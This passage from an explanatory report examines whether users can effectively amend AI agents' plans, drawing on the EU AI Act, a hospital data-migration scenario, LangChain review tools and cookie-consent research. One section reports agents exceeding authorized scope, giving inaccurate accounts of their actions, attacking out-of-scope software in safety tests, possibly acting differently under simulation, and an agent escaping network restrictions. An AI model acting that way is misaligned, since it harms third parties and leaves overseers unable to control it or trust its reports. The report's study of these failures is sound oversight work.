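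The powers to disregard, override or reverse an AI system's output don't clearly amount to a right to amend it. Disregarding a plan means rejecting it, and reversing a decision means undoing it afterward. Overriding comes closest, since a person can replace the system's decision with her own. But if she crosses out step three of a plan, Article 14 doesn't expressly require the system to accept the change and carry out the other steps. A provider could argue that it complies by letting her reject the plan and do the work herself.

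Article 14 could also be read more broadly, though its wording doesn't settle the matter. If each step of a plan counts as an output, overriding one step while keeping the others has the same effect as amending the plan. The article also says that oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it. For an agent that carries out long plans, a regulator might reasonably conclude that a choice between accepting everything and stopping everything isn't enough.

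The duty also covers only high-risk systems. The AI Act puts certain uses in hiring, education and lending, among others, in that category, so an agent that ranks job applicants could fall under Article 14, while one that orders pizza or edits a web page usually wouldn't.

The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed it, the National Law Review reported. It will apply from December 2, 2027, to the high-risk uses that the act lists, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws. Until then, the companies mostly decide what users can change.

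### Whether agents keep to an approved scope

Editing a plan is useful only if the agent stays within what the user approved. In September 2026, after internal tests, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, and in some tests it failed to disclose accurately what it had done.

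Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in the model. It had become less likely to give up before finishing a task, but it sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. A model that looks for ways around obstacles may also try to get around limits set by a user.

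The inaccurate reports may be as serious a problem for an approver as the extra actions. In interviews and a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they wanted to be able to work out afterward what an agent had done. If the agent's account is unreliable, a user who deletes a step can't easily confirm that the agent skipped it.

The UK government's AI Security Institute found similar behavior in GPT-6 Astra, the model that GPT-6.1 Astra was meant to succeed. It ran simulated security tests in which the model could attack other people's software projects by inserting malicious code. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. An older model, GPT-5.5, never did so, though the institute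 gave it fewer tests.

In some of these tests, Astra's instructions prohibited anything not listed as in scope, and it attacked anyway. Sometimes it acknowledged in its reasoning that an action was out of scope but went ahead, for example because it judged the action harmless. The institute ran the tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and Astra may have behaved differently because it recognized a simulation. The results therefore don't show how often the released product ignores its users.

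In another incident, this one outside a simulation, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions on September 20 and reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to work offline. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had better precautions. The agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

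None of these cases involved a person editing a plan, so they don't show how often an agent restores a step that its user removed. They do show that some recent models have gone beyond limits that people had set explicitly. Deleting a step may set a weaker limit, because the edited plan omits the step but may not give the agent a reason to avoid it. A user who doesn't want her code published would be safer saying so in the plan than just deleting the publishing step, and safer still blocking the publishing tool.

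## How a right to edit an AI system's plan could lose its effect

Suppose a hospital is moving its patient records to a new supplier. The supplier's AI agent drafts a plan for the move, which the hospital's records manager can edit and must approve before the agent carries it out. Under the draft, the agent would copy the records over a weekend and delete the old copy after seven days. The manager wants to keep the old copy for 90 days in case files turn out to be missing. The supplier pays to store the old copy, so it would rather delete it soon.

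Suppose she values staying with the old supplier at 0, the plan as drafted at 10, and the plan with a 90-day copy at 40. Her edit is then worth 30 points, as much as the amendment that cuts the road budget from 80 to 50. In this example, the supplier is the operator and its agent is the planner. Either could make her edit useless, and so could a badly designed form or an office rule that nobody meant as an obstacle.

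| What the manager runs into | Condition that fails | Legislative counterpart | Who could bring it about |
|---|---|---|---|
| The form has no field for how long to keep the old copy | She can offer the change | A full amendment tree, or a rule that lists the permitted amendments | The operator, the planner, or nobody on purpose |
| Any edit voids the whole plan | The change gets its own decision | The blocked vote | The planner or the operator |
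| An edit needs a second signature, but approval doesn't | The change needs no extra support | The 60-vote threshold | The operator, or the hospital itself |
| An edit restarts a check just before a deadline | The change carries no unrelated penalty | Article 49.3 | The operator, the planner, or nobody on purpose |
| The agent redrafts the plan after she approves it | The change survives | A conference committee | The planner, the operator, or nobody on purpose |

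The last column is inference. The documented evidence covers how agent software works and how websites ask for consent, and it includes no case of an operator or a planner trying to weaken someone's right to edit a plan.

### A form with no field for the change

The manager can change the plan's dates, the order of the departments and the names of the contacts, but not how long the old copy lasts. She can leave a comment, but nobody has to act on it, much as a senator can file an amendment that never becomes pending.

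Agent software already lets developers set limits like this. LangChain's tools for building agents include one that pauses an agent before certain actions and waits for a person. According to LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the developer decides which responses the person may give to each kind of action. In one example, the reviewer can approve or reject a database command, but a code comment reads "No editing allowed". Where the developer allows editing, the reviewer can change the details of an action but can't replace it with a different one. Some tools also drop any detail they have no field for. If the hospital's deletion tool accepted a folder name but no date, a date that the manager added could disappear.

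A developer may have good reasons for such limits. A small mistake in a database command can destroy a lot of data, and a reviewer who isn't a programmer may be safer if they can only approve or reject the plan. The developer may also just not have thought of retention periods when designing the form.

The planner could produce the same result through its wording. If the last step reads "complete the standard close-out", the manager doesn't see the seven-day period, so she doesn't know to change it. A senator facing a full amendment tree is better off, because she at least knows which amendment she couldn't offer.

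### Steps that stand or fall together

Now suppose the manager can change the seven days to 90, but the system marks the whole plan as void if she does. She has to choose between the original plan, worth 10, and no plan, so she accepts the original. A French government puts members of parliament in the same position when it demands a single vote on a bill.

Some steps do depend on each other. The hospital can't safely close the old system before someone has checked the copied files, so an edit that removes the check should stop the later steps. But keeping the old copy for longer doesn't prevent the records from moving. The manager can test whether a dependency is real by asking the agent for a valid plan that includes the 90-day period. If the agent can write one, the edit didn't need to cancel the original plan.

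Planners can also bundle actions into one step without any software rule. If a manager wants the check but not the removal in a step called "verify the copy and remove the old archive", deleting the step would also remove the check. She can rewrite the step if she notices the problem and the form lets her. The experiment by He and colleagues included a planning error of this kind, in which two currency trades shared a step, but nothing suggests the assistant was protecting the step from edits.

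Training could make accidental bundling routine. If a developer rewards a planner whenever users accept its plans unchanged, and users edit bundled plans less often, the planner may learn to bundle even though nobody asked for this. This is a guess, not an observed result.

### A sign-off for edits only

The hospital may let the manager approve the agent's plan by herself but require the security officer to sign any plan she has edited. She is then like the senator whose amendment needs 60 votes when the bill needs only a majority.

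The officer can discourage edits without refusing many of them. Suppose asking for his signature takes the manager time worth 5 points, and she can still approve the original plan if he says no. If he agrees half the time, asking gains her 15 points on average, which is more than the time is worth, so she asks. If he agrees one time in ten, asking gains her only 3 points on average, so she approves the original plan. Because few people would ask, the hospital would record few refusals.

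A reasonable argument for the extra signature is that the supplier may have tested the agent's usual plans but not the manager's changes. The argument is weaker if the agent writes a new plan for each customer, because then nobody has tested the original plan either.

LangChain's settings let developers treat editing and approving differently, but they don't include a second signature for edits, so this device remains an inference. The operator could add the requirement, but a hospital could just as easily create it by combining a rule about who may approve a plan with one about who may change a technical document.

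### A restart before the deadline

Suppose the old contract ends on June 30, and the hospital owes a late fee if it runs past that date, which the manager counts as a loss of 35 points. The plan reaches her on June 22. The move starts at once if she approves it, but if she edits it, the system repeats a ten-day safety check and the hospital misses the deadline. The edited plan is now worth 40 minus 35, or 5 points, and the draft is worth 10, so she approves the draft.

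If the plan had arrived on June 1, the same edit and the same check would have had no downside for her. Whoever decides when the plan arrives therefore also controls the downside of changing it. French members face a comparable problem under Article 49.3, when the consequences of insisting on an amendment have little to do with the amendment itself.

The deadline also weakens her power to reject the plan. Rejection now leaves her at −35 instead of 0, so she would accept some plans that are worse for her than staying with the old supplier.

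LangChain advises reviewers to change the details of an action conservatively, because a large change may lead the model to reconsider its approach, run a tool several times or do something unexpected. This advice gives reviewers a reason to leave the draft alone, although LangChain presumably wrote it to prevent accidents. A late plan could also have an innocent explanation. It may come from an operator that wants a quick approval, or from an agent that took three weeks to collect the information it needed.

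### A plan that changes after approval

A manager's edit can also be lost after the form accepts it, even if nobody penalizes her for making it. Suppose she changes a plan so that a copy is kept for 90 days instead of seven, then approves it. Over the weekend, a file transfer fails, and the agent writes a new plan in response. It works from its own earlier draft, so the new plan keeps the copy for only seven days. In a legislature, a conference committee can likewise drop an amendment that both chambers have debated.

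An edit can also get lost without a new plan. In He and colleagues' system, the agent turned the edited text into specific actions, and only some participants could correct these before they ran. If the manager can't correct the actions, she depends on the agent to turn "keep the old copy for 90 days" into the right command, possibly months of work after she wrote it.

LangChain has built a precaution against one version of this problem. When a reviewer changes an action, the model's record still contains the original. In one of the software's two review modes, the model therefore receives a note with the result. The note contains the action that ran, an explanation that a person replaced the original on purpose, and an instruction not to issue the original again. Developers can reword the note or turn it off. The precaution suggests that models might otherwise repeat the original action,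 but LangChain gives no figures on how often this happens.

Ordinary programming mistakes can have the same effect. LangChain lets developers write a condition that decides which actions need review, and the software evaluates it again when the agent resumes. If the second result differs, the action can go ahead and the software ignores the reviewer's decision, even if it was a rejection. LangChain warns developers about this fault.

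### What cookie banners show

Cookie banners on websites offer the closest large body of evidence. European law requires websites to ask visitors before storing most tracking cookies, which are small files that let a company recognize a browser. Visitors have a formal right to refuse, but the website or its software supplier designs the banner and usually wants them to accept. An operator that designs an approval screen is in a similar position.

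Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that inserted consent banners into their everyday browsing. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. Participants could still refuse on a later page, but 93.1% of their interactions never went beyond the first. Some said the banner had forced them to accept.

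These participants also had something like a right to amend, since they could consent to some companies or purposes and not others. They used it in 17 of 1,280 answers. But putting the detailed options on the first page lowered consent by 8 to 20 points, so the detail affected people's choices even when they didn't select among the options themselves.

The sample of forty young, mostly university-educated people was small, and the next experiment had a different result. Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021), in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, asked 228 people to judge the look of eight invented news sites, each with a different consent banner. Most agreed to everything, whatever the design. In a second experiment with 255 people, they reversed the designs, for example by making "agree" the option that took extra clicks. Hiding "agree" and preselecting refusal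 both shifted choices toward refusal.

Bielova, Litvine and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions*, put the consent rates in those two experiments at 94% and 53%. They suggest that years of manipulative banners may have taught people to click "accept". If so, the null result in the first experiment is weak evidence about whether design matters, because almost everyone would have consented anyway. In their own experiment with 3,947 people in France, an earlier banner's design still affected what people chose when they later saw a neutral one. Managers' habits might therefore not change at once if a supplier replaced a bad approval screen with a fair one.

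Findings on the effects of color and emphasis are less consistent than those on hidden options. Bielova and colleagues found that highlighting the decline button had a substantial effect. In *Designing Consent*, Lin (2026) varied the banners that US volunteers saw on real websites over a week and found that colors and button order made little difference. Hiding an option behind extra clicks had a strong effect in that study too.

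A choice can also fail after someone has made it. In May 2026, Clarke and Mehrnezhad, in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility*, used an automated browser to reject cookies on 602 websites. The sites then sent an average of 44.5 requests to trackers, compared with 218.5 on sites where the browser had accepted. So refusing worked fairly well, but sites with a notice were already sending 43.4 such requests before the browser made a choice, and on 62% of the 602 sites the number rose after the refusal. Small increases may reflect differences between two visits to the same page. Stronger evidence comes from an earlier study of 97,000 sites, which Clarke and Mehrnezhad cite. It found that 65.4% of the sites with a reject option still set advertising or analytics cookies after a visitor had refused them.

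Other sites honor a refusal but charge for it. *Thou Shalt Not Reject* (2023) examined 45,000 websites and found 280 where visitors had to accept tracking or pay. These sites sent 42 times more tracking cookies than sites with ordinary banners. The practice was more common among popular German sites, at 8.5%.

The people in these studies were trying to reach a web page and had little reason to think hard. Graßl and colleagues' participants rated their own deliberation at 21 on a scale from 0 to 100. A records manager has more at stake and may have more time. Consent banners also mostly test refusal, which takes less knowledge than rewriting a plan. The studies show that a designer can make a formal choice much less effective without removing it. They don't measure how large the effect would be for a professional who reviews one important plan, though it is probably closer to the banner results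 for someone who reviews forty routine plans a day.

### Where the comparison with legislatures is weakest

A software company can change its approval screen overnight, whereas a majority leader has to work within precedents that a simple majority can overturn, and a French prime minister can't amend the Constitution on his own. The company could also remove the edit button altogether. If it weakens the right indirectly instead, the likely reason is that a law, a contract or a customer's expectations require the button. Where nothing requires it, the manager should worry more that the company will openly remove it.

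The comparison with Article 49.3 of the French constitution covers the penalty for rejecting a proposal, but not the risk to the proposer. A prime minister who misjudges the Assembly loses his job. An AI planner can't threaten to resign, and it loses nothing if the manager rejects its plan, although its operator may lose a customer.

The planner may also have no preference about the outcome. In the road-budget example, the chamber loses 30 points because the proposer wants 90 and the deciding member wants 50. A planner that aims for 50 and misses by up to 10 in either direction will propose between 40 and 60, so she loses at most 10 points if she can't amend the proposal. The serious cases arise when the operator's interest has shaped the drafts, as in the hospital, or when training has given the planner a lasting preference that its users don't share.

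The manager can ask the agent for another plan or use a competitor's, whereas senators can't easily get a bill from a different majority leader. Suppose she could get a plan worth 40 elsewhere, but the time and trouble of switching would offset 15 of that. She will then refuse any plan worth less than 25, so the supplier has to improve its offer even if she never leaves.

The researcher Eric Drexler makes this kind of choice central to his "open agency" model. Some AI models would produce a variety of plans on request, others would help people compare them, and others would carry out limited parts of the chosen plan. He argues that people should handle important tasks this way rather than hand them to a single opaque agent that both plans and acts. Most plans would go unused, and he considers a poorly explained plan a good candidate for rejection. In this arrangement, the manager can reject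 the seven-day plan without having to edit it.

A choice of plans helps her only if they differ in what she cares about. Ten plans from the same supplier may differ in every detail except the seven days. Asking for another plan is also of little use on June 22, and changing suppliers becomes much harder once half the records have moved.

Drexler expects planning models to treat goals as instructions that people can change, whereas a single goal-driven agent might defend its goals. A commenter on *The open agency model* objects that systems with many parts can be just as resistant to change, citing corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies. The commenter wants specific designs analyzed before anyone assumes that their goals are easy to change. This seems right, since separate roles help only if the parts that check a plan are independent of the part that wrote it and capable enough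 to find the plan's faults.

The manager decides alone, so she can make any edit the system allows without finding 50 colleagues who agree with her. Deciding alone also protects her from packages in which two of three members each gain a little but the group as a whole loses. As long as she understands the plan and has no deadline, the worst plan she will accept is about as good as staying with the old supplier.

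But the approver also reads the plan alone. When a leader fills the amendment tree, 99 other senators can see it, and any of them can complain in public, withhold consent or move to table one of his amendments. If the approver misses the seven-day deletion, she has no colleague who might catch it. She also can't overturn the operator's rules by a vote. On balance, she can make a change more easily than a senator can, but she has a harder time defending her right to make it.

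### Safeguards and what they cost

The hospital could insist that it, not the supplier, decides which parts of a plan its staff may edit. The contract could guarantee a free-text field for changes the form doesn't anticipate and require the supplier to announce any change to the approval screen in advance. This would deal with the missing field and with an operator that rewrites its rules overnight. The hospital would need people who understand the software and would have to accept responsibility when its own edits break something.

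Small customers may lack the staff or bargaining power for this. Nouwens and colleagues faced a similar problem with websites, most of which get their consent banners from a few suppliers. They proposed that regulators set requirements for those suppliers, so that only lawful designs reach the market. Regulators could treat makers of agent software the same way, though a standard form that suits insurance claims might not suit hospital records.

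The hospital could also write standing rules that apply to every plan, such as a ban on deleting records within 90 days of a move. Lin's results support this approach. One choice in the browser served people better than even the best banner on each site, mainly because they didn't have to keep answering the same question. But the ban would also stop the manager from deleting a faulty copy early when she had good reason to.

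The system could store the version of the plan that the manager approved and compare each action with it before the agent acts. If the agent needs to depart from the plan, it would stop and show her exactly what has changed since she last approved it. She could then see that the seven days had returned without searching a new document for them.

The comparison works best for things a computer can check, such as a date, a folder or a spending limit, and badly for an instruction like "archive the old records carefully". Drexler prefers small steps with fixed budgets and deadlines, which helps because each step leaves less to interpret. He also wants independent monitoring to guide how plans change along the way.

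The main drawback of requiring approval for each new plan is interruption. An agent that often has to replan, as Magentic-UI did on hard puzzles, would need the manager's approval each time, and a manager who gets a dozen requests over a weekend may stop reading them. Pausing the work can itself be dangerous if half the records are in one system and half in the other, so the plan also needs safe places to pause.

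**Equal effort for editing and approving.** France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, requires that refusing cookies be as simple as accepting them. According to Bielova and colleagues, recent French case law also indicates that a banner must offer a way to reject cookies on its first page, and the regulator has fined several companies. An AI operator could similarly put the options to edit and approve a plan on one screen and require the same signatures and waiting time for each.

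Editing will always take more work than clicking "approve", because the manager has to write something. The rule can only remove the effort that comes from the procedure. If edited plans need a safety check, the supplier would have to run it on unedited plans too. If the hospital approves 100 plans a month, ten of them edited, a two-hour check takes 20 hours when it covers only the edited plans and 200 when it covers them all. The supplier could instead check neither kind, or check only plans that involve something risky, whoever wrote them.

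The manager should also be able to change her mind. Habib, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Okay whatever*, tested 12 versions of a cookie banner on 1,109 people during a shopping task. The design that met the most objectives showed the options on the banner itself and kept a button on the page for changing the decision later. A similar button at the hospital would let the manager extend the seven days on the fifth day, when the first missing file turns up.

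Rules about design need to be enforced. Nouwens and colleagues found that only 11.8% of the 680 British sites they examined met three basic legal conditions. In 2026, Clarke and Mehrnezhad still judged half of 1,058 cookie notices to be in breach. The two studies used different tests, so the figures don't show how much websites improved.

**A tolerable default makes it easier to reject a plan.** If the hospital arranges in advance for the old supplier to continue month by month, the loss from missing the deadline might fall from 35 points to 5. The edited plan would then be worth 35 on June 22, well above the draft's 10, so she can wait for the safety check. She can also refuse any plan worth less than −5 to her, whereas before she would have accepted almost anything above −35. Similarly, in Romer and Rosenthal's bridge example, voters who already have a decent bridge are harder to overcharge.

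The hospital has to pay for that option whether or not it uses it. The move may also take longer if nobody fears the deadline, and staying on an old system with security problems in the meantime isn't safe.

The manager must know what will happen if she doesn't approve the plan. A good fallback gives her no bargaining power if she believes that rejecting the plan will shut the hospital down. Research on cookie banners shows that people can misunderstand a default. Bielova and colleagues cite a survey in which 48% of users thought that declining cookies would block or break the website. In Lin's experiment, many people closed the banner without choosing, and many of them misunderstood what would happen next.

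The default should sometimes be to go ahead. Lin calculated that, among cookie banners that show every option clearly, the best default for people who don't choose was to accept cookies, because most of them preferred that. If a hospital manager doesn't reply, her silence may be a good reason to continue a backup she has already approved, though it is a poor reason to delete patient records.

A log of each edit would show what the manager asked for, whether the system accepted the change, who altered it afterward and what the agent finally did. The last entry should come from the systems that held the records, not from the agent's summary. The hospital could also occasionally make a harmless edit, such as changing the time of a routine report, and check whether the agent carries it out.

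Asking managers whether they feel in control would be a poor test of whether they are. Graßl and colleagues expected people to feel less in control when a cookie banner hid the option to refuse. But participants reported feeling more in control, perhaps because the button that led to the hidden option was labeled "Manage options".

A count of accepted edits could also mislead. A supplier might accept hundreds of changes to dates and contact names but none that costs it money, just as a French government can accept fifty drafting amendments before a blocked vote. The useful log entries record changes that the supplier had a reason to resist. Somebody has to find those entries, and the hospital has to protect the log because it may contain details about patients.
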